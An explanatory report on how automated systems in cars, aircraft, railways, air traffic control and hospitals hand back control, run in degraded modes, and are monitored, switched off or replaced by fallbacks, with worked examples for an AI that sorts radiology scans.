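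Carmakers argued that the standard would cause more "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. This is plausible in principle, because a system that must react sooner has less time to rule out false alarms, but there is little evidence on how often it happens. Land Line's *NHTSA*, from the truckers' trade press, reports that the agency opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. Truckers have also blamed phantom braking on overpass shadows and on guardrails along curves. These reports show that phantom braking happens and can be dangerous, but we can't calculate a rate from them without the number of miles driven.

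The standard includes track tests for false activation, such as driving over a steel plate in the road. These tests can catch a known fault but can't measure how often a rare one occurs. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car brakes needlessly less than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 miles of representative driving without one needless activation. Even a rate of one in 100,000 miles would mean 120,000 needless activations a year among a million cars that each drive 12,000 miles. NHTSA is now asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it needs to judge whether a stricter requirement would save more people than it injures.

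### Ten seconds to take back the wheel

In both of these arrangements, the person is already flying or driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars in which the driver may be doing something else. It sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways. The system, not the driver, has primary control while it is on, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. The first version of the regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised this to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

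When the system reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver is watching a film on the car's screen, UNECE requires the film to stop at that moment. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving, and it strengthens the warning within four seconds.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its own lane, decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and needs at least another 160 metres and nine seconds to stop. The system therefore has to issue the demand early for anything it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway.

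The ten seconds are not guaranteed. After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve by itself, as a car with automatic emergency braking does.

Most drivers can take the wheel from an automated car well within ten seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. But many of these studies forced drivers to hurry by giving them only a few seconds before a crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, so a ten-second limit would be too short for some people.

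Drivers need longer to understand the traffic around them than to grab the wheel. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Regaining control of the car can take even longer. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

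| What the driver has to do | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Take over, on average across many experiments | About 2.7 s |
| Take over with no urgency, slowest driver | 25.7 s |
| Learn where the surrounding cars are | 7 to 12 s |
| Judge how fast they are moving | 20 s or more |
| Steer steadily again | 35 to 40 s |

These results come from simulators and laboratory tasks, and drivers on a real motorway may be more careful or more distracted. They still suggest that ten seconds is enough to regain control but not always enough to make a good decision. Gold and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *"Take over!"* (2013), where drivers given five seconds' notice reacted faster than those given seven, but their reactions were generally worse.

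A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds and changes lane without knowing what is alongside may be in more danger than one who is slow to respond, because the slow driver's car is still driving itself and will stop if nobody takes over. It would be safer for the car to keep helping with steering and braking for half a minute after the takeover.

Stopping in a motorway lane is safer than continuing to move with nobody driving, but the stationary car may be hit from behind. The amended regulation's provisions on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres allow for a car that can reach a safer place, such as the hard shoulder.

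### When approving the rule is enough

In all these systems, somebody reviews the rule for acting before the machine uses it, because nobody can review each decision in time. Reviewing the rule instead of each decision is reasonable only under certain conditions.

A system should act before a person can review only when the shortage of time is real. A flight crew with four seconds to respond can't usefully check a TCAS order, but a designer who alerts a reviewer late, as Uber did with its operator in Tempe, has created the shortage.

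The situations also have to be similar enough to test in advance, and the rule has to stay the same after approval. TCAS always gives the same output for the same inputs, and ACAS X uses a table that doesn't change in flight, so regulators can test the same logic that will make the decision. A developer who updates a driving model every few weeks has to repeat the tests each time, or the approval won't cover the version in use.

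Regulators need measured rates for both kinds of error under realistic conditions. Aviation comes closest, with its large collections of simulated encounters and radar recordings. The benefit of automatic emergency braking is fairly clear, but its rate of false activations is uncertain, which matters more as regulators require it to work at higher speeds.

Everyone involved must know whose instruction takes priority. At Überlingen, two instructions that would each have been safe alone were fatal in combination. A hospital that lets software start a treatment would need a clear rule for what a nurse does when a doctor has just ordered something else.

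Automatic action also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same judgement. The lane keeping car has its minimum risk manoeuvre, and an aircraft has stall and ground warnings that take priority over TCAS. In Tempe, Uber had switched off Volvo's system and was relying on a person who had almost no time to respond.

Finally, someone has to check afterwards how the rule performed, using records made at the time, and be able to change it quickly, because the same error can recur in every machine that uses the rule until it is corrected. Aviation authorities reviewed the Überlingen collision well but took 13 years to make the corrected software compulsory in Europe.

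These conditions favour actions that people can undo. Software that calls a stroke team to the scanner could meet most of the conditions, since a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of the team's time. Giving the clot-dissolving drug without a doctor's check could not meet most of them, because nobody can take the drug back if it causes a bleed, and a doctor usually has the few minutes needed to check.

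## Degraded modes in aviation and railways

Even well-tested equipment sometimes fails, and a train or aircraft then has to keep operating with whatever still works. A good degraded mode specifies five things in advance: what triggers it, which functions are lost, what limit on speed or volume makes up for the loss, who is in charge, and what must happen before normal operation resumes. If designers leave one of these out, staff have to decide it during the emergency.

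### How a train runs without full protection

The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers on a cab screen how far and how fast they may go. This permission is called a movement authority. In *full supervision*, the train has all the data it needs to enforce both limits. ETF's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) describes this as full protection against speeding and against running past the end of the authority.

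ERA's *On Sight (OS)* and *Staff responsible (SR)*, two chapters from the EU rail agency's handbook for drivers, describe what happens when the European Train Control System (ETCS) can't fully supervise a train. Each country's infrastructure manager sets the speed limits, and the German ones below come from DB Netz (2022).

| | On sight | Staff responsible |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Another train may be on the track ahead | The train has to move without a normal movement authority, for example after a radio failure |
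| What is lost | Assurance that the track is clear | Assurance that the track is clear and the points are set correctly |
| Speed limit in Germany | 40 km/h | 40 km/h, or 20 on some lines |
| Who is in charge | The driver | The driver, usually after the signaller authorises the movement |
| How it ends | The front of the train leaves the marked area | Usually, trackside equipment orders another mode, such as full supervision |

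In both modes, drivers normally have to "run on sight", which means going slowly enough to stop within the stretch of track they can see is clear. If a driver takes 2 seconds to react and the train then slows by 0.7 metres per second every second, it stops in about 110 metres from 40 km/h. From 160 km/h, it needs about 1,500 metres, much further than a driver can usually see. The lower speed therefore makes up for the lost protection, but ten kilometres take 15 minutes at 40 km/h instead of about four at 160 km/h.

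ETCS also checks that the driver has noticed the change. If the driver doesn't confirm the switch to on-sight running within five seconds, the train brakes. To enter staff responsible mode, the driver has to hold down a button for two seconds.

Staff responsible mode offers limited protection. ETCS can limit how far the train may travel and force a stop if it goes further, but Germany sets this distance to "unlimited". Unless the driver enters a shorter distance, safety there depends on the speed limit and on the driver stopping at the next marker board. While the train is stationary, drivers can also change the speed limit that ETCS enforces, and ERA makes them responsible for choosing a reasonable value.

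On lines where the movement authority arrives by radio, the train also needs a rule for when messages stop arriving. In Germany, it brakes if the last message is more than 40 seconds old. A train at 200 km/h covers about 2.2 kilometres in that time, but ETCS still enforces its last authority. According to ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, the train can release its brakes if a new message arrives. If it stops without one, its authority then ends where it is standing, and the driver can't go on until the signaller gives permission.

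Degraded modes don't help if the system doesn't detect its own failure. In October 2017, a signalling computer on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales restarted and lost its temporary speed limits. The signallers' display still showed the limits as active, so trains kept running without them until a driver noticed the next morning. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2019 that one train had approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the temporary limit was 30 km/h.

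### The British flight-planning failure

An airliner can't slow to 40 km/h, so air traffic control limits the number of aircraft instead. NATS, Britain's air traffic control company, had to do this on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, when its flight plan processing system stopped working. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), commissioned an independent panel to investigate, and the panel reported its findings in *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

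A valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris triggered the failure. The software had to find the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected the first two candidates, which the European flight-plan system had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was "DVL", the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight seemed to leave British airspace before entering it.

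The main system shut itself down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. The two systems had separate rooms and power supplies but ran the same software, because the designers had mainly meant the backup to cover hardware failures. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed this requirement when writing the code. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without this combination of circumstances occurring.

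Staff could still type in flight data by hand at seven terminals. This cut capacity from a typical 700 to 800 plans an hour to about 60. Controllers also had stored data for the next four hours, but it became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. The staff therefore spent most of their effort on updating flights already in the air, while NATS limited departures:

| Time | Flights allowed per hour |
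|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | 360 |
| 12:20 p.m. | 60 |
| 1:00 p.m. | 30 |
| 3:24 p.m. | NATS begins to ease the limits |
| 6:03 p.m. | No limits |

Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure, which the panel called a significant achievement. But airlines cancelled flights for about 300,000 passengers. Another 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers didn't get home until the end of the week, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and other flights were full. The panel put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million.

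The degraded mode protected aircraft well, but it had no workable way to return to normal operation. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. The team waited more than four hours to call Frequentis Comsoft, which says it found the solution within about 30 minutes. No single person was in charge of the incident. Airlines and airports could not question NATS until 11:45 a.m., more than three hours after the failure.

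NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to reach 80 percent of the automatic system's capacity by hand. It also argued that manual entry on this scale would cause too many errors. The panel agreed that this was not worthwhile, though the case is closer on cost alone, since ten years of extra staff would cost about £108 million, not much more than this one failure did.

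A cheaper remedy would be to set the faulty plan aside and continue with the others. NATS replied that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the faulty data, which seems right. The software could set aside one bad plan, alert an engineer, and stop only if several more failed soon afterwards.

The CAA's panel also questioned whether giving overwhelming priority to safety had held back progress on resilience. NATS faced a penalty of only about £1.8 million, so others bore most of the cost of its failure.

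### Air France 447

NATS had hours to adapt to its degraded mode. The crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute. Their aircraft, an Airbus A330, has computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Airbus calls the different ways in which these computers respond to the pilot *control laws*:

| Law | What the pilot's stick does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Asks the computers for a change of flight path or a roll | The computers prevent a stall, excessive bank and other dangerous states |
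| Alternate | Works much as before for climbing and descending, though rolling may feel different | The computers still limit the forces on the aircraft but no longer prevent a stall |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces in proportion | None |

In a *stall*, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. If all the flight computers fail, the pilots can use a trim wheel and the rudder pedals to keep the aircraft steady while they try to restore the computers.

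On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The speed readings became unreliable, so the autopilot switched off and the controls changed from normal to alternate law. The French investigators, BEA, described what followed in their final report (2012).

The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet and lost speed. About 46 seconds after the autopilot switched off, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

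Alternate law had triggered as intended, but other parts of the degraded mode were inadequate. A message informed the crew that they had lost protections, but nothing on the screen clearly identified unreliable airspeed as the cause. The captain was resting, and the two copilots had no clear division of tasks. Neither had trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Alternate law stayed on until the end of the flight, even after the speed readings returned.

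The stall warning made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Other crews had coped with the same change of mode, so it did not make an accident inevitable. BEA examined 13 earlier cases of lost airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft, and apart from some deliberate descents, the crews had kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. But the crew in this accident lost the automation's help just when they knew least about their situation, and regaining steady control can take time. The drivers in the takeover experiments described earlier needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

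Pilots can usually stay safe for a while by holding a known pitch and engine power, which is roughly what the procedure for unreliable airspeed requires. If the aircraft did this automatically for half a minute, the crew would have time to read the messages and agree who does what. Training also helps, and since March 2019 American airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in flying manually with unreliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall.

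### Taking off with a known fault

Airlines can prepare more calmly for faults they find before departure. An aircraft has thousands of parts, and grounding it for every broken one would be very disruptive and add little safety. A *minimum equipment list* specifies which equipment may be out of service at departure, under what conditions and for how long.

The manufacturer or the regulator draws up a master list for each aircraft type. The airline then writes its own, which can be stricter but not more lenient. Each entry gives the number of items installed, the number that must work, and any extra steps for mechanics or pilots. For example, an aircraft may have to fly lower if one of its two air-conditioning units is out of service. The captain can refuse to fly even when the list allows it.

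Most entries also have a repair deadline:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Set individually for the item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The time limit for flying with equipment out of service starts the day after somebody records the fault. The limit matters because a missing backup is much more likely to be needed over a year than during a single flight. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, can normally be out of service for up to ten days in most European airspace.

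The list's weakness is that mechanics can use it to deal with a symptom without finding the fault. In August 2008, mechanics in Madrid found that a temperature probe on a Spanair MD-82 was heating up on the ground, which it should do only in flight. The equipment list allowed the aircraft to fly without the heater, so they disconnected it. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, and the alarm that should have warned them did not sound. The crash killed 154 people. Spanish investigators could not establish why the alarm failed, but a single faulty relay could explain both the alarm failure and the probe heating on the ground. If the relay was at fault, the aircraft had already lost its alarm without anyone recording it.

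### Runtime assurance

Engineers could write down in advance what each mode of ETCS and the A330 does. This is much harder for a controller that uses machine learning, because nobody can test its response to every situation. *Runtime assurance* limits such a controller while it operates. A monitor watches the system and switches to a simpler, verified controller while recovery is still possible.

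Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the case for a design called Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In one of his examples, a computer has two programs for sorting a list: a fast, complicated one that may contain errors, and a slow, simple one that is easy to prove correct. The computer can run the fast program and check the result. If the result is wrong or late, it runs the simple program instead, provided it has reserved enough time.

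For a moving machine, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the present state. Engineers describe the state by a list of numbers *x*, such as position errors and speeds. For many simple controllers, they can calculate a matrix *P* that marks out a safe region:

$$x^{T}Px \le 1$$

The simple controller can bring the machine back to its target from any state inside this region without breaking a limit. The complex controller can operate freely while the machine is well inside the region, but the monitor must take over before the machine leaves it.

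Braking gives an easier example. If a car travels at speed *v*, the switch to the simple controller takes time $t_s$, and the brakes slow the car at rate *a*, the distance it needs is

$$d = v\,t_s + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres a second, with braking of 4 m/s², the braking itself takes 50 metres.

| Switching delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 10 m | 60 m |
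| 2 seconds | 40 m | 90 m |

The monitor therefore has to switch while the obstacle is still at least 60 metres away in the car with the half-second delay, and at least 90 metres away in the car with the two-second delay. If engineers assume a half-second delay and it is really two seconds, a car that switches at 60 metres hits the obstacle at about 35 mph. On a slippery road that halves the braking force, even a car with the half-second delay needs 110 metres.

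The sensors also limit the car's speed. If they can detect obstacles only within 70 metres, the car with the two-second delay can't safely drive at 20 metres a second, however good its AI is, and has to stay below about 17. This is the same kind of limit as the 40 km/h in on-sight running.

Switching too early is also a problem, because a monitor that always takes over at 90 metres would often brake for cars and people that the complex controller would have handled without trouble. The designers also need a rule for giving control back, such as waiting for several seconds of clear road, or the car may switch back and forth.

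The simple controller can steer the machine instead of stopping it. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The system waits until almost the last moment because pilots would switch it off if it kept interrupting them.

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard describes a complex function, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. It also covers the inputs, since a monitor that receives bad data will make bad decisions. This design appeals to manufacturers because they can concentrate the strictest testing on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are simpler than the AI.

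### What European aviation rules ask of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives runtime monitoring a smaller role. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which an AI component is meant to work, then check during operation that its inputs stay within those conditions and its outputs stay within set limits. Developers must also show that they chose the training data well and tested the model properly. If they can't rule out some remaining risk, they should add another layer of protection, such as a conventional backup that takes over.

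In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EUROCAE and SAE, two standards bodies, have been working on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. The standard focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service.

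ASTM's approach relies on the monitor to contain a controller that engineers can't fully verify. EASA wants good evidence about the AI itself and treats the monitor as an addition. EASA's caution is reasonable for a task like recognising a runway in a camera image. A monitor can easily measure whether an aircraft is too low, but it can't detect that the AI has overlooked a vehicle on the runway unless it has another way to detect the vehicle.

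### When the monitor or the fallback fails

Runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail. Suppose a complex controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one error in 1,000, and the simple controller fails once in 10,000 attempts. If these failures are independent, the system fails about 1.1 times in a million hours. This is a large improvement, but regulators expect failures that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

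The system fails much more often when one fault can affect both the controller and the monitor. If 1 percent of the controller's errors come from a fault that also disables the monitor, such as a bad sensor, the system fails about 11 times in a million hours. Making the monitor's software perfect would then hardly help. NATS had an extreme case of this problem, because the same flight plan stopped both its main system and its backup.

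A monitor can also take control from a crew that is flying safely. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Because the two wrong readings matched, the computers rejected the correct one, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. According to BFU, the crew later switched off part of the air-data system, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the faulty protection. This degraded mode made the flight safer, although it had left Air France 447 without protection against a stall.

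The simple controller's response may also be wrong for the situation. Stopping is an easy fallback to verify, but engineers can prove that a car will stop within 60 metres without proving that it is safe to stop there. In San Francisco, stationary robotaxis blocked emergency crews.

Despite these problems, an AI with runtime assurance is safer than the same AI without a monitor. But developers should use the fallback regularly, show that the monitor has separate sensors where it needs them, measure the switching delay on the real machine under heavy load, and test both controllers with the same bad data. NATS's backup had passed its safety checks, but nobody had tested what would happen if it received the flight plan that had just stopped the main system.

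## Working without the AI in hospitals and emergency dispatch

On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. Staff could not see test results or appointments, and did not even know which patients were on their wards. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024), in *When all computers shut down*, describe how they kept going:

| What the hospital lost | What staff did instead |
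|---|---|
| Patient records | Wrote notes and orders by hand and kept them in binders. Laptops with a mobile connection gave access to a national health record. |
| Laboratory system | Labelled tubes by hand and carried them to the laboratory. Results came back by phone, and a few days later as printed sheets. |
| Image archive | Photographed scans with smartphones |
| Newborn identification | Had two midwives check each handwritten tag |

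All this takes longer than using a computer, so the hospital also cut its workload. When possible, ambulance crews took patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere, laboratories ran only critical tests, and surgeons postponed operations that could wait. Over eight weeks, emergency visits were 16 percent lower and operations 41 percent lower than in the same weeks of 2019. Heart catheterisations, many of them urgent, stayed at about 27 a week. The pandemic may explain part of the fall, but a good degraded mode should produce this pattern.

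The earlier queueing example shows why the cut was necessary. If working on paper slows the twenty reviewers from 30 to 45 seconds per request, the average wait at 24 requests a minute rises from almost nothing to about 12 seconds. At 60 seconds per request, requests arrive faster than the reviewers can handle them.

### What paper costs

Handwritten charts also lack the automatic checks in electronic ones. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, compared paper drug charts with the electronic prescriptions after the electronic system failed in critical care at King's College Hospital in London. They found 26 medication errors and one unrecorded allergy among 47 patients. Pharmacists had double-checked only some of the paper charts because of when the system failed.

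Even a planned shutdown with a backup ordering system involves delay. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that turned off its main system for 90 minutes in the middle of the night. Staff placed only 22 orders in that time, and each took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete. Without a figure for an ordinary night, we can't tell how much of that time was due to the shutdown, which a stroke team would want to know before relying on the backup.

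After the computers return, staff still have to enter or scan the paper records. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, a study of three Swedish hospitals, found that workload rose substantially during the breakdown, and it warns of copying errors when staff enter the notes later. These errors can also affect the output of AI tools. If a nurse enters a 2 a.m. blood pressure at 9 a.m. without correcting the time, a sepsis program may treat it as a current reading.

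Hospitals can prepare for some of this cheaply. With a ward list printed every few hours, Hillel Yaffe's nurses would have known who their patients were. Parkview Health, an American hospital group, has set up a more elaborate backup, an isolated, read-only copy of patient records. Clinicians can open it on a phone when the main network is down, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*.

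### The CrowdStrike outage

Many hospitals can lose the use of their computers on the same night. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It corrected the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet services for ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike outage began. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days.

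These figures estimate technical disruption, not harm to patients. A service that looks offline from the internet may still work inside the hospital, and staff may be unable to reach a service that looks online. At ECU Health in North Carolina, about 60 percent of the 14,500 devices crashed, but patient records stayed available to anyone with a working computer or phone (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*).

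ECU Health recovered most devices within a day, but it started slowly. Staff reported the first crashes at 1:30 a.m., but the executive on call didn't hear about them until 3:40, and the command centre opened at 5:30. Specialists then phoned every unit, and staff put sticky notes on broken computers to avoid reporting them twice. It also helped that the failure happened at night, when fewer people were using the servers that deliver the patient records.

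### Who is harmed

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 316 reported harms from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. Patients with strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries were at risk because a delay of minutes can harm them. Others, such as cancer patients, were at risk because their treatment depends on digital equipment and they can deteriorate quickly.

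The collection is useful for planning but can't show how often an outage injures somebody. It doesn't count the patients who were unharmed during outages, and 184 of the 316 reported harms come from Reddit posts. Clinicians screened the posts for relevance, which is a much weaker check than comparing them with medical records.

Diverting ambulances moves some of the harm to other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments that still had their computers when ransomware hit a nearby American health system for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more of them left without seeing a doctor. Diversion also lengthens the journey. Hillel Yaffe is 50 kilometres from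 the nearest larger specialist hospital, or nearly 40 minutes at 80 km/h, which is a good reason to divert patients with mild injuries rather than those with strokes.

### Dispatching ambulances on paper

London's ambulance dispatch system failed in the first hour of 1 January 2017, one of the busiest nights of the year, and stayed down until about 5:15 a.m. Control room staff wrote down calls with pen and paper.

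An earlier failure in London shows what can go wrong in such a change. In October 1992, the ambulance service introduced dispatch software that lost track of ambulances, sometimes sending several to one patient and sending others from too far away. The official inquiry's 1993 report found that the control room then switched to a partly manual method using printed call slips. On 4 November, the software slowed down and froze because a programmer had left in code that used a little more memory with every ambulance sent. The backup computer didn't take over because the developers had set it up only for fully computerised working. Staff couldn't print the calls already in the system, and went back to paper, radio and telephone.

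The 1992 freeze happened in the early hours of an ordinary night and caused little disruption. On New Year's Eve, staff would have had far more open calls to recover. A dispatch centre therefore needs a recent list of open calls and ambulance positions stored outside the main computer. It also needs someone to check the paper slips for duplicates, or two calls about the same accident will bring two ambulances while another patient waits.

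### An AI that fails without stopping

A drop in an AI tool's accuracy is harder to notice than a crash, because the answers still look normal. Accuracy can drop after a hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the model, for example. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* warns that a hospital may not discover such a decline until it shows up in patients' outcomes.

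Jeff Gautney, chief information officer at the Chicago health system Rush, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems* that clinicians expect hospital software to be completely consistent: "Every time I put in A, I will always get B." AI isn't that consistent, so Gautney relies on front-line staff to notice when something is wrong. Staff should have an easy way to report problems, but hospitals can't depend on them to notice every error. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists went along with many wrong suggestions.

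In August, the American patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) asked hospitals and clinicians to report AI errors and near misses. In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk, 31 percent had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35 percent were unsure whether they had seen an error, which may be the most worrying result. The survey is small and doesn't give an error rate, since nobody counted the correct outputs.

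Counting the AI's misses gives a firmer basis for a decision. Suppose an AI checks emergency head scans for bleeding, a radiologist later reads every scan, and the hospital sees 42 bleeds a week. The AI normally misses about four of them (10 percent), but after a fault it misses about 13 (30 percent). If the hospital acts whenever the AI misses nine or more in a week, it has a 92 percent chance of catching the fault in the first full week. Without a fault, the AI would still miss that many by chance about once a year.

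By then, the faulty AI has missed about eight more bleeds than usual. A hospital with only one bleed a day would need six weeks to collect the same evidence. Running the AI every morning on a fixed set of old scans with known answers would be quicker. This finds a broken update the same day, but it can't detect a problem with today's patients or a new scanner, so a hospital needs both checks.

### The off switch

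Somebody must then have the authority and means to turn the tool off. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that hospital technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design the off switch before a tool launches. UCHealth in Colorado can immediately switch off its AI agents, which handle administrative work and can't order tests or treatment.

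Besides stopping the computation, the switch should remove old flags from the screen, tell users that the AI is off so that nobody mistakes missing flags for an all-clear, and reorder the worklist. A named person on every shift also needs to know that the decision is theirs. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, which draws on interviews with laboratory experts in Austria, gives the same advice for other computer failures, which is to make someone explicitly responsible for stopping and restarting and to check the records in a structured way afterwards.

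### Several tools, one provider

A hospital may not control when its AI tools stop working. Many AI products send their data to a model run by another company, so one outage there can stop the program that writes up consultations, the clinical chatbot and the tool that drafts discharge letters all at once. If three tools are each unavailable 0.1 percent of the time and fail independently, all three are down together for about a thirtieth of a second a year, but if they share a provider and fail only when it does, that rises to nearly nine hours.

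A second AI provider is an imperfect backup because it can fail at the same time as the first. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of about two to three hours, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*. This can happen when providers share a supplier or when customers leaving one service overload another. Johnny Yu, an analyst interviewed by ITPro, still recommends arranging for several models, but notes that a conversation in progress can't simply be moved to another one. He also advises checking a tool's outputs after an outage before relying on them again.

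Governments could also interrupt a model's service. American lawmakers have introduced bills that would require developers to be able to shut down dangerous AI systems. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes an executive who warns that a shutdown could disrupt users' work overnight. A hospital should therefore ask each supplier which model its product depends on, and count the tools it would lose if that model became unavailable.

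### Four levels for an AI that sorts scans

Many hospitals use AI to move urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list. When the AI stops working, the list needs another order, and the choice greatly affects how long an urgent scan waits. Suppose twelve scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and one shows a bleed. With the AI working, the radiologist reads that scan first if the AI spots the bleed and last if it misses it. Without the AI, the hospital can use a *fixed clinical order*, which ranks scans by the reason for them. For example, suspected strokes and head injuries with reduced consciousness go before mild headaches. Assume this order puts four scans in the urgent group, which includes the bleed 80 percent of the time.

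| Order of the list | Average wait for the scan with the bleed |
|---|---|
| AI that finds 90% of bleeds | 5.5 minutes |
| Fixed clinical order | 13.5 minutes |
| AI that finds 70% of bleeds | 16.5 minutes |
| Order of arrival | 27.5 minutes |

The faulty AI is worse than the fixed clinical order but still much better than the order of arrival, so switching it off helps only if staff have the clinical order ready to use. In this example, the AI and the clinical order perform equally well when the AI finds about 75 percent of bleeds.

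The invented hospital could define four levels:

| Level | Trigger | Staffing | Test before moving up a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal use.** The AI sets the order of the list. | The AI passes its daily test, with fewer than nine misses a week. | One radiologist reads every scan. | None |
| **Advice only.** The AI marks scans, but staff set the order. | Nine misses in a week, a new scanner or model version, or repeated complaints from staff | A senior radiographer puts each scan in its clinical group. | Engineers explain the problem, and the AI misses fewer than nine of the next 42 bleeds. |
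| **AI off.** Staff use the fixed clinical order and see no AI marks. | A failed daily test, no answer within two minutes, or a provider outage | The radiographer continues. A second radiologist comes in if an urgent scan waits 15 minutes. | The correct version is running, passes the stored scans, and works for a day with its results hidden. |
| **Paper.** Staff write requests and results by hand. | The records or imaging network fails. | A second radiologist, a runner, and a clerk who logs every scan and phone call | The network is stable for an hour, and two people have checked the urgent paper results against the electronic record. |

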